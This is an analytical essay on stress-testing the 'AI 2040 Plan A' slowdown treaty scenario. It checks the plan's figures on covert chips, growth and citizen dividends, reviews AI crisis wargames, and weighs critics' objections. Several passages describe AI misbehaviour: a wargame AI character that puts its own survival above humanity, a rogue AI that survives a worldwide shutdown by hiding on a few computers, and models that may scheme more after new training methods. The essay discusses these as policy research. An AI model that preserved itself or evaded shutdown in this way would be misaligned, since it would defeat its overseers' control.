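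The other countries get less attention. Kokotajlo admits to 80,000 Hours that he and his co-authors "sort of handwave" over how the negotiations go and how much power each country ends up with. Persuading the other countries to accept some of the terms looks hard. Compute and robots are split 35 per cent to America, 20 per cent to China and 45 per cent to everyone else. An American adult receives a dividend of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while the average for people elsewhere is $1,200 and then $9,000, so the American dividend goes from about 38 times as large to about 111 times. "AI 2040 Plan A" calls this unfair and describes it as a concession to political reality. But as the gap widened, a country such as India or Brazil would have more reason each year to demand new terms, and a complete scenario would show one of them doing so.

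The assumption that America acts wisely is larger than it first appears, because it has to hold through the elections of 2032 and 2036, when a candidate could promise to leave the deal. The scenario gives two reasons why voters might stick with it. First, AI systems become so good at forecasting that people use them to judge what politicians propose. Second, leaving gets more expensive each year, as more data centres are built that would be destroyed. By 2035 most Americans live on a dividend that depends on those data centres, so a candidate who wanted to leave would threaten their income. The second reason is more convincing because it depends only on voters not wanting to lose money.

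The success of alignment research is also stipulated, but it depends on facts about nature, and no government can bring it about by choosing well. Kokotajlo argues that the first step is to get AIs that do research and are honest enough to trust with ordinary work. He finds it plausible that a billion of them, working at 100 times human speed, would solve the rest of the problem in a few years. He doubts that human researchers could do it in ten. By his account, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect the plan to fail at the first step, when officials approve systems that only seem honest. The option of a longer pause helps if everyone can see that the problem is unsolved, but not if officials wrongly believe they have solved it.

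### Checking the hidden chips

A reader can test many of the plan's figures with simple arithmetic. The easiest first step is to compare two numbers that describe the same thing.

If the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029, a covert project with about 500,000 has 0.25 per cent of the total. If half of the world's compute goes to research and half to serving customers, the project has 0.5 per cent of the research compute.

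The total of 200 million is consistent with the rules on declaring chips. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, the world has 280 million. The 2,800 threshold applies up to a year after the deal begins, and the research group Epoch AI finds that global capacity doubles about every seven months. At that rate, 200 million becomes 280 million in less than four months.

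The share that inspectors miss is harder to pin down. *Introducing Plan A* gives it as 1.5 per cent, but uses the figure in two ways. Alexander first says that the two governments can find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which sounds like a share of the world's stock. He later says that America can be confident of knowing where at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips are. The two readings give very different covert projects:

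| Stock | Size in 2029 | 1.5 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 200 million | 3 million |
| A country with a sixth of the world's compute | 33 million | 500,000 |
| A country with a fifth | 40 million | 600,000 |

The figure of 500,000 therefore fits only if 1.5 per cent refers to a national stock of about 33 million. That stock is very likely China's, since the deal later allots China a fifth of the world's compute, and in Alexander's discussion of cheating, China hides 1.5 per cent of its own compute. This reading depends on an estimate of China's stock in 2029.

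According to Hamamoto, the scenario itself uses a different calculation. About 1 per cent of compute sales cannot be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners have retired the chips. Analysts locate half of this compute using satellite images. The remaining 0.5 per cent comes to 1 million H100-equivalents worldwide. A government that secretly controlled half of them would have 500,000, which gives a project of the same size.

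America has most of the world's compute, so it could hide more than China. 1.5 per cent of its stock would be at least 1.5 million, and Chinese inspectors would have to worry about a project three times the size of the one that worries the Americans. The plan depends on Beijing's confidence as much as on Washington's, so a reviewer should run the covert-project model for both countries.

Whether such a project would need more than a decade depends on how much having few chips slows it down. Suppose the leading developer in Plan D has 20 million H100-equivalents (an invented figure) and takes a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence. A project with 500,000 has a fortieth as many, so it would need 40 years if speed were proportional to chips. An estimate of ten-odd years is sensibly more cautious, because the transparency that makes the deal easier to check also lets the hidden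 project read all the research that everyone else has to publish.

By 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents, 300 times as many as in 2029. To return to the 2029 level, the two sides would have to destroy data centres holding about 99.7 per cent of them. If they missed 1 per cent, 600 million would survive, three times as many as existed when the deal began. Even so, destroying most of the new chips would slow a race.

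The estimated cost of verification looks about right. According to the interview's summary, the first round of equipment would cost several billion dollars, and verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. If the American military budget is about $1 trillion, the data centres under construction in 2028 cost $2 trillion, so 0.1 to 1 per cent would be $2 billion to $20 billion.

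### Checking the economy

Alexander explains the limit on growth with an example. If America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, America would be nine times bigger after ten years. America's economy would multiply by 2.5 each year and China's by 2, so if they started out equal, the ratio after ten years would be (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about 9.3. This gap is enough to explain why China would want both countries to accept the same limit.

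The growth figures also agree fairly well. Hamamoto gives about 50 per cent for 2032, and 80,000 Hours gives about 85 per cent by 2032–33, which fits if growth was still speeding up. If output then doubled in each of the six years from 2034 to 2039, the total increase would be 1.5 × 1.85 × 2⁶, or about 178-fold. According to a footnote in the scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, which would need only another 13 per cent or so from 2030 and 2031 combined. But the figures work only if growth reaches the limit in nearly every year, with no recessions or years lost to political crises.

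That footnote originally said "200x orders of magnitude", which would mean a number with about 200 zeros. A reader pointed out the mistake in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, and the rest of the footnote makes clear that the intended meaning was 200 times. The mistake is harmless, but it shows why a long scenario needs readers who check the footnotes.

Growth this fast is possible in the model because AI workers multiply as quickly as factories can make chips and robots. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that the scenario has 60 million AI agents in 2033, running continuously at 20 times human speed. They do as much thinking as 1.2 billion people working around the clock, or about 5 billion people working 40 hours a week, which is more than the whole human workforce. The agents can only do desk work until there are enough robots, which helps to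 explain why about half of Americans still have jobs that year.

Employment afterwards is less clear. 80,000 Hours reports that 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work in 2036–37. Hamamoto, reading from the scenario's own dashboard, gives an employment rate of 52 per cent in 2033 and 17 per cent in 2038. If both sources were measuring the same thing, employment would double in a year or two while machines were taking over more of the work. More likely, they used different versions of the scenario or counted jobs differently. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should say which version it comes from.

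The citizen's dividend was the weakest number in the original plan. Alexander gives it as $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years. Output could at most double each year, so its growth explains at most a fourfold rise, and the remaining factor of 16 needs another explanation.

He attributes the increase to the dividend being pegged to compute, which grows faster than the economy. World compute rises 300-fold between 2029 and 2034, which is about threefold a year, or tenfold over two years. The peg explains part of the increase but leaves a factor of more than six unexplained. It explains even less if the limit on growth was already holding compute to one doubling a year.

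Hamamoto's October figures for the dividend are $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. That is a 22-fold rise in three years, while output could grow at most eightfold. Fees on compute and robots fund the dividend, and the share of work done by AIs and robots rises from about 20 per cent to about 85 per cent over the same years. If the fees rose in line with both output and that share, they could grow as much as 34-fold, so the revised dividend is possible.

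The dividend is still enormous. Paying $1 million to each of about 270 million American adults would take $270 trillion a year. The American economy produced about $30 trillion in 2025. If it grew by 50 per cent in 2032 and 85 per cent in 2033, then doubled twice, it would produce about $333 trillion in 2035, plus whatever growth came before 2032. The government would have to pay out most of that output as dividends. The original dividend of $1.6 million per adult would have taken $432 trillion, which is the country's entire output in 2035 if the economy also grew by about 30 per cent before 2032.

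Price adjustments could account for some of the gap. A footnote explains that machine-made goods become very cheap while land becomes more expensive, so the result depends on the prices used to convert future dollars into today's. Fully explaining the gap would require the economic model. AI 2040 Plan A describes its exact figures as uncertain and expresses confidence only that AI would make governments rich enough to support everyone. The plan needs only this weaker claim. A dividend of $100,000 would replace most people's wages just as well, and would cost less than a tenth of output in 2035.

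### The authors' odds

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors' estimates of the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, range from about 5 to 20 per cent. He also recalled a figure of about 15 per cent for total catastrophe if they do, and compared the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a similar risk, about 17 per cent. On these figures, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is about 4 to 17 per cent (0.05 × 0.85 to 0.20 × 0.85).

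He gave both figures from memory. The authors' written estimates put a lower chance on governments adopting the plan and a higher risk if they do. Hamamoto takes the estimates below from a supplement Lifland wrote to compare the plans. The first column of figures shows the range across five of the authors. The other two columns show Lifland's central estimates, assuming that governments attempt the plan from early 2029.

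| Plan | Chance of happening | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: the leading developer slows down | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

With these numbers, the chance that governments adopt Plan A and also avoid an AI takeover is only about 2 to 11 per cent, and the chance that they adopt it and reach a great future is about 1 to 6 per cent. These figures may differ from Kokotajlo's partly because "something like" Plan A covers more than Plan A, and because some people would not call an AI takeover a total catastrophe if the AIs treated people well.

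Lifland writes that he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. The authors disagree about how much better. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 10 per cent (Kokotajlo) to 55 per cent (Greenblatt) under Plan D, but only from 70 to 81 per cent under Plan A. Greenblatt therefore expects a much smaller improvement from replacing Plan D with Plan A than Kokotajlo does.

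All five think Plan D is the most likely to happen. It is far more dangerous than Plan A, but because it is so likely, it contributes about as much to the total chance of avoiding a takeover, between 6 and 12.5 per cent on Lifland's figures.

For someone deciding whether to campaign for Plan A, the difference between the two plans' chances of avoiding a takeover matters more than either chance alone. On Lifland's figures, replacing Plan D with Plan A raises that chance from 25 to 72 per cent. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance by 0.47 of a percentage point, which is a large effect for a small shift, and the campaign need not be likely to succeed to have it. But the 72 per cent has to be roughly right, and it depends on the scenario's stipulations that American governments stay wise for eleven years and that researchers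 can solve the alignment problem.

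## Using games to see how other actors respond

Someone who writes a scenario alone decides what every actor does. The writer knows what the plan needs from Beijing, so it is tempting to have the Chinese leadership choose whatever lets the story continue, especially since any resistance means the plan needs another repair. The writer may also never think of the best countermove. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Asking whether the world is in equilibrium has the same limit, because it catches only the moves the writer can imagine.

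A tabletop exercise hands these decisions to other people. One player acts as the Chinese leadership, another runs an American AI company, and they take turns deciding what to do. The player running the company has no reason to rescue the treaty and may look for loopholes in it. The AI Futures Project thinks its own game produces scenarios roughly in equilibrium because each participant follows the incentives of an assigned role. That is true only if the participants understand their roles, and an American graduate student playing Xi Jinping will resist the plan, but perhaps not in the way Xi would.

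### Designing the game

A team testing the draft treaty described earlier, with its chip register and data-centre inspectors, needs players for both governments and for the people who would lose most from the deal, such as an American developer and a presidential candidate who wants to withdraw. Extra roles slow the game down, and some add little. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes early trials of a game called Intelligence Rising in which teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it had little to do and seldom affected the outcome. A game about a pause should still include a rich country outside the treaty, because that country could hire the researchers left idle.

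Each player gets a written brief with goals that may conflict with the plan. The best person for a hostile role is someone who would resist the plan in real life, such as a former company lobbyist or a China specialist who doubts that Beijing would ever admit inspectors.

Some moves have to be secret, because the game cannot test verification if everyone can see every move. At the start, the Chinese player might privately tell the umpire how many chips to leave off the register, and the American player should have the same chance to cheat.

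The length of a turn determines which problems can appear. A turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the AI researcher Steven Adler, describes the AI Futures Project's game, in which each 30-minute round covers a few months. A guard who turns away an inspector could cause a crisis within days, and a two-year turn would reduce that crisis to one roll of a die. The team could use six-month turns and switch to one-day turns when an inspection goes wrong.

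Somebody also has to decide what happens when moves conflict. In a free-form game, players may attempt anything and an umpire judges the result. Fixed rules use tables and dice, which makes runs easier to compare but builds the designers' beliefs into the tables. A rule that inspectors find a hidden site 30 per cent of the time settles much of what the treaty's supporters and critics disagree about. In the earlier invented example, cheating was worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery was below 37.5 per cent, so a sensible Chinese player would cheat under this rule but might stay honest if the figure were 45 per cent. The team should play the game with both figures. In a free-form game, the umpire has to make the same judgement in a couple of minutes while a dozen people wait. If the umpire writes down the odds before each roll, readers can at least dispute them later.

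Finally, the team has to decide where the plan enters the game.

| How the plan enters | What the game tests |
|---|---|
| It is in force when play begins | Whether it survives the other players |
| One player's brief is to pursue it | Whether the others accept it, and on what terms |
| It is one option among several | Whether anybody would adopt it |

The middle version matches the rule behind Plan A, with America as the player pursuing the plan.

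### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form role-play at Oxford and Cambridge, and its designers turned it into a structured game in 2019. It usually has four teams of two or three people. Two play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team may take two policy actions of its own invention and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", which shows how advances depend on one another. All the teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power, and uses these scores and dice to settle what happens. Most games lead up to "radically transformative AI", a level of technology that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A final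 dice roll determines whether the system is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, led the facilitators through a structured comparison of what they remembered. They grouped the recurring events into 12 clusters, several of which matter for a pause:

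- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, usually at least one party with substantial research capacity broke it in secret.
- In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- Government teams mostly reacted to problems that AI had already caused, and their policies soon became outdated.
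- When an American election moved the presidency from a Democrat to a Republican, existing agreements usually suffered.
- No company team ever delayed its final system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game and many of the players knew about the dangers.

The facilitators also saw better outcomes when players paused before reaching the most advanced systems, though they thought this perhaps less realistic.

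The more the rules produced these patterns, the less the patterns reveal about the world. The designers made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so the governments' slowness is partly a product of the design. The rules also schedule elections every second turn, regardless of the players' interest. When there was a treaty, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it wanted to cheat, which strongly hinted that cheating was worth considering. The companies' refusal to delay is harder to attribute to the rules, since they were explicitly invited to delay and many players personally favored it, but the victory conditions still rewarded finishing first.

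The facilitators acknowledge most of these limits. They designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they talked to one another throughout, so their impressions were not independent. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. They tended to portray China as careful about safety and more predictable than the United States, which may reflect the players more than Beijing. Start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, so the game missed the role that companies like OpenAI went on to play.

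Intelligence Rising was mainly a teaching tool, and nobody used these 43 games to compare how games went with and without a particular plan. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern the most advanced models. That version is closer to a policy test, but the paper excludes it.

### Games since 2025

The AI Futures Project's game is more directly connected to scenario writing. According to the group's *About Us* page, more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed *AI 2027*, and the group had run the game more than 30 times. The game takes 8 to 14 players four hours. It opens in April 2027 of that scenario, when an American company has built an AI that outperforms the best programmers and China has stolen a copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last point where its story feels anywhere near a robust prediction. From then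 on, governments might do almost anything. Every run has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war.

The scenario supplies the game's opening, and games helped shape the scenario, so agreement between the two is weak evidence for either. The opening also limits which plans a game can test. For example, a game that begins after AI models have been stolen cannot test a plan to prevent that theft.

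One player takes the role of the AI. Adler played this role, and a dice roll gave him a character that was not evil but would put its own survival above what was right for humanity. He points out that he is not a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than those a real one would make. A plan that lets the humans beat Adler has therefore passed an easier test than it would face in reality.

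In another game based on *AI 2027*, the ending rested on the players' opinion. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes this exercise, held in Washington, in which the AI openly went rogue and the players shut it down worldwide by unplugging all the servers. Locking everything down took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The humans counted this as a loss because they largely agreed afterwards that the AI would find a way to rebuild its power, but nobody played that part out. The delay is still useful to anyone drafting a pause, because it raises the question of how many weeks would pass between the order to stop and the last machine shutting down.

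The group has also tried a version close to Plan A, with an American government more worried about AI and more competent than the group expects the real one to be. One participant reports that the humans won easily because they managed to pause. In a second game, the Chinese government was the wise one, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power to bargain with, and could not even persuade Brazil to back its proposal against American wishes. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have pushed harder, although it had only about nine months before superintelligence. Each version was played only once, so the difference could be due to who was playing, but both results fit Plan A's claim that the deal depends on an American offer.

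RAND's games are shorter and narrower. Its "Day After AGI" exercises present players with a crisis and ask what the American government should do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the players simulate a committee of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios over a year, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, which works out at 13 or 14 players a game. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of simulations is now in the hundreds.

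The committee format suits questions about whether Washington is ready. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) uses a biological crisis to propose early-warning systems and better counterintelligence, along with playbooks for using them. The format is less useful for testing how Beijing would respond, because all the players advise the same president. A team with a draft treaty could still use it to play out one day of a crisis, such as the morning after a guard turns the inspectors away.

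Governments have taken part in similar exercises. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day session with the think tank CIGI for participants from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes it as a scenarios exercise with breakout groups, so it may have been closer to scenario planning than to a game with opponents.

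### Comparing runs with and without the plan

A game in which the treaty holds shows little until the team knows what would have happened without it. The team should therefore play the same opening with and without the treaty, using the same briefs and umpire. If the dice give the AI dangerous values in one version, it should have the same values in the other. Different groups need to play each version, because people who have seen one ending will play differently the next time. The team should assign the groups by lot. Before anyone plays, it should write down what counts as failure, using its list of conditions for the good ending.

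Even a careful comparison needs more games than most teams can run. Suppose, as an invented example, that four of five games end badly without the treaty and one of five ends badly with it. If the treaty made no difference and the five bad endings fell at random among the ten games, a result at least this favourable to the treaty would still occur about 10 per cent of the time.

A plan can also survive every game in a small set and still have a high failure rate. If a plan had a 45 per cent chance of failing in each game, it would have a 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent, chance of surviving five in a row. Five games without a failure therefore give a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 45 per cent on the failure rate. Kokotajlo imagines running Plan A 100 times, but real games are expensive.

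| Runs, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

Playing 59 four-hour games with a dozen players each would take about 2,800 person-hours. The bound would also apply only to the game. If the umpire's table overstates how often inspectors find hidden chips, every run contains the same error, and more runs will not reveal it.

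A few games are much better at finding a plan's weaknesses than at measuring how often they occur. A weakness that appears in one game in five has a 67 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five games, and the team can learn from a single appearance. If a Chinese player finds a way to wreck the treaty, the team can add that move to the written scenario and see what changes the treaty needs.

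Language models could make it easier to run a game many times, but they don't always choose as human players do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared more than 100 national security experts with language models simulating such players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but particular actions differed significantly. The discussions that the models simulated among teammates had what the paper calls a "farcical harmony", and telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. These are serious faults if the models are meant to play opponents who resist. The models were early ones, so a team should repeat the comparison with current models before relying on them. A thousand runs with one model may also vary much less than runs with a thousand different opponents.

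### How games go wrong

A game's results can mislead if the players share the designers' views, and recruitment by word of mouth makes this likely. Five of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. The AI Futures Project lists company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists among its past players, but no Chinese officials. Such players may know a lot about AI and still agree too quickly that a pause is worth its drawbacks. A team can invite a few of the plan's declared opponents to play, and ask them afterwards which moves they held back because the rules or the other players discouraged them.

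Umpires can also protect the plan. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise in which the US military's Joint Forces Command tested new ways of fighting. It combined live troops with computer simulation and involved about 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He expected the Americans to listen to his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When the American fleet came within range, he struck first with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

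The controllers stopped play, refloated the fleet and started again under tighter constraints. They told Van Riper's side to switch on air-defence radars in places where American forces could find and destroy them, and not to shoot at the aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest, and the American side won. Joint Forces Command had a reason to restart, since ending the exercise in the first few days would have left thousands of real troops unable to practise the later stages. But its report later acknowledged that the constraints had scripted the outcome, so the victory was no evidence that the new methods worked.

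A team testing a treaty may face the same choice. If the Chinese player breaks the deal in the first turn, it is sensible to restart, because a dozen people still have the afternoon free. The team should record the first game as a failure of the plan and write down every rule it changes. Any later success depends on those changes, so the plan needs some way to bring them about in the real world.

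The last mistake is to read results as forecasts. In about a third of the more recent Intelligence Rising games, the contest for chips was the main reason for China's actions against Taiwan. The designers decided how much chips mattered and what consequences an invasion would have, so this share is not the probability of a war over chips. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who are experienced facilitators, write that running the games made them much more worried that an AI race could lead to military conflict. The games may have shown them a real danger, but the facilitators had also helped write the rules under which the losing side so often attacked.

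## Answering objections, rerunning the plan and revising it

Publishing a plan as a scenario lets critics make specific objections. A critic of Plan A can name the chapter in which it stops being believable, which isn't possible with a general proposal like "international coordination on AI". The planners then have to work out what each objection would change if it were right. It might change the starting conditions, add an option they missed, show that one of the plan's mechanisms would fail, or show that the plan would work but lead to an unattractive ending.

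*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's proposal, separates two complaints that most reactions mix together. The critic gives some reasons to think the plan would miss its authors' own goals, and others to think it would destroy things he personally cares about. Authors can often fix the first kind of problem by revising the plan, but revision won't satisfy a reader who wants a different future.

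Zvi gathered reactions to Plan A and reduced them to ten common objections, some of which contradict each other. For example, some critics think the plan is too fast, while others think it is far too slow. He takes this disagreement as a sign that the scenario gets something right, but it is weak evidence, because a plan halfway between two camps can still be wrong.

### Would leaders accept the starting point?

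Plan A needs a president who believes, by 2029, that superintelligence is close. The loudest objection in Zvi's survey is that it isn't close, so large sacrifices to slow it down aren't justified. Zvi disagrees, but he writes that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. The authors cannot answer this objection within the scenario and can only defend their forecast.

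A reader of the announcement listed ways the forecast could fail. Investors might lose patience before AI earned enough to pay for the data centres. Power and chip-making equipment might run short for years. Capable robots might take much longer than expected. The AI Futures Project replied that an investment slump was possible but unlikely, because AI companies seem close to automating their own research and much office work. It had modelled the shortages and found them too mild to prevent the growth in the scenario.

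That reply relies on the forecast the reader was questioning, so rerunning the plan would be more useful. If investment collapsed in 2028 and recovered in 2033, AI probably would not dominate the 2028 election, and the next president would have little reason to seek a deal. China would gain five years to build its own chip supply, so an American offer in 2033 would be worth less to it. Slower economic growth would damage the plan much less. Zvi thinks the plan's growth figures are too optimistic but that its recommendations hold without them.

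Washington might also refuse the deal even if the forecast is right. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that authors stress-testing a policy can't just assume the political transformation it depends on. This is a good reason not to cite the scenario as evidence that a president will want the deal, though readers can still learn from it what would happen to a president who did. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are not at all good at predicting what will be possible in a few years. That may be true, but it doesn't make his own forecast better than theirs.

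One reader objected that Plan A treats "China" as a single actor, when the deal could enrich ordinary Chinese people while reducing the power of the leaders who have to sign it. Someone replied in the thread that without the deal those leaders would lose the race to superintelligence, and possibly their power or their lives. Another critic, whom Zvi quotes, expects Beijing to accept equality with America but never a treaty that makes American superiority permanent. Plan A gives America 35 per cent of compute and China 20 per cent. Zvi concedes that if this critic is right, there may be no terms that both countries would accept.

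The authors think a covert project would probably fail and so would not be worth starting. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China gains from signing and cheating anyway, because the deal slows America down. But China would get that benefit even if it complied, so it is a reason to sign, not to cheat. The objection does suggest that China might sign, wait for the gap to close, and then leave.

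### Options the plan left out

Nationalisation appears only in Plan B, the plan to sabotage China. In Hamamoto's account, that plan merges the staff, chips and methods of the major American laboratories into one project under the president's ultimate control. A government could also take over the companies and then seek a deal with China. Stopping work at one state project might be easier than stopping it at several companies with shareholders and lawyers. But Plan A relies on rival companies to watch each other and report dangerous research, and a single project would have no domestic rival. Kokotajlo also thinks a dictatorship becomes much more likely when one person controls an army of AIs and nobody has a comparable one. These are reasons to expect a nationalised version to go badly, but it deserves its own branch because a frightened president might well try it.

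Another reader asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A would not dismantle the chip supply chain. They could destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that equip the factories. The reader estimated that if the deal then collapsed, rebuilding and training advanced AIs again might take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to revive the deal. The group replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry was a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in Plan A, where everyone else has far more computing power, but could be decisive if everyone else had given up theirs.

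The reader was less worried about covert projects. He believed that most AI chips wear out after about five years and that a secret project could not buy new ones. He also thought that even a very capable hidden AI would need factories and robots before it could threaten anybody, and that other countries would notice them.

He also wrote a short scenario about how hard it is to regulate methods. India's leading company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the AI has also become more capable. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an ocean data centre is harming fish, and it is already busy with complaints about bias in a European model. By the time it has talked to the Indians, two American companies seem to have copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest that models trained this way may be scheming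 slightly more. The president has to decide whether to threaten other countries over a test score in the same week that he is dealing with a war in the Middle East.

This is one of the best objections to Plan A because it uses the plan's own method, playing out a scenario. In the story, the regulation fails even though nobody cheats or behaves stupidly. The reader concluded that governments could not slow progress in methods by more than about half this way, and that they are better at controlling physical objects such as chips. When 80,000 Hours raised the danger that regulators would misjudge ambiguous research, Kokotajlo answered that rival companies would have an incentive to expose it and that a slower pace would give regulators time to learn.

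### Does open research spread dangerous methods?

Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models. A reader of the announcement thought this could be fatal, because someone might publish a method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. A register of large data centres would then be no help. He wanted training methods kept secret, much as governments restrict research on nuclear weapons. Researchers would need security clearances, and Chinese and American officials would always be present in each other's laboratories.

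The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A does try to slow the discovery of new methods, and that a company earns less from a discovery it has to publish. Romeo Dean, a co-author, later conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation, because publication alone might not discourage research enough. The group also warned that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

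A second reader, apparently Lukas Finnveden, asked what would happen once the secret laboratories found the dangerous method. Both governments would know it, and each could secretly run it on hidden chips. The deal would survive only if each government feared misaligned AI so much that it refused to use the method even while suspecting that the other was using it. Governments could be worried enough to sign a treaty without being that afraid. The advocate of secrecy wanted the delay before the discovery and did not claim that the arrangement would be stable. He thought that after the discovery humanity would have a 95 per cent chance of extinction within three years, even if only the two governments had the method.

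Kokotajlo has a more general reply to people who fear small hidden projects. If a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, a leading company with hundreds of times as many chips could probably do it in a few months, so anyone who believes in such efficient methods should be even more alarmed by the present race. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that Plan A would work if such methods exist. They may be unlikely, though. A commenter on Zvi's survey thinks sudden breakthroughs needing far less computing power than the leading models have been rare, and sees no reason for Plan A to make them more common.

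Ajeya Cotra of METR, the AI testing group, argues for openness from experience in Planned Obsolescence. METR had recently spent months preparing a public report on the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. It had to justify every piece of information it wanted to publish by linking it to that risk. Its staff could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people cannot read, but could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss all of them. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

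With open research, outsiders could check whether a company was following a rule without having to guess in advance which facts mattered. Cotra admits that this would wipe out some extremely valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. She expects governments to settle for a weaker system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop.

Another reader noted that publication is also permanent. A government that regretted it could stop new papers but could not recall those already published. This conflicts with Plan A's principle of reversibility, but the authors accept the conflict because they think openness makes dangerous research much easier to catch.

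### More chips or better methods

Plan A lets the world keep building data centres and relies on the threat of destroying them if the deal collapses. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve, doubts that countries would carry out this threat. A country that destroys its rival's data centres, like one that fires nuclear weapons, can expect retaliation. The retaliation would destroy its own data centres, and with them much of its economy, so it might prefer to let a violation pass.

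Kokotajlo wants the threat to be costly, so that nobody uses it over a tariff. He thinks governments would still carry it out if they expected to lose everything, and would use ordinary diplomacy for lesser disputes. But he describes a case in which the threat fails. A new American president favours AI, alignment research has made real progress, and American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries are only half convinced, but they fear the economic damage too much to act, so the companies go ahead and no chips are destroyed. If the safety argument is wrong, the deal has failed.

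Each year, a country would have more to lose by leaving the deal. That is supposed to keep voters in the deal, but it would also make their governments increasingly reluctant to punish a country that broke it.

Davidson would restrict chips and let methods improve, like the project contributor mentioned earlier, who calls his version "Plan A*". If the deal broke down, companies would have to build new data centres before they could race at full speed, which would take years. Kokotajlo finds this very reasonable and says he would be happy with it. He still prefers the published version, partly because nobody can uninvent a method, and gives two further reasons:

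- A bigger model of a familiar kind is probably only slightly riskier, while a new kind of model could defeat the existing safety techniques.
- Safety may be expensive. If a safer design needed ten times the computing power, a world that kept building could absorb the cost in a year or two, but a world with a fixed supply would slow down tenfold.

The choice between growing the chip supply and improving the methods depends partly on which failure seems more likely. Growing the chip supply is dangerous if the deal collapses and nobody destroys the data centres, while improving the methods is dangerous if companies discover something that regulators don't understand. Davidson's version is still only a sketch, so someone should play it out in as much detail as Plan A to make the comparison fair.

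### Objections to the ending

Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He would still welcome an attempt, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S, the shutdown.

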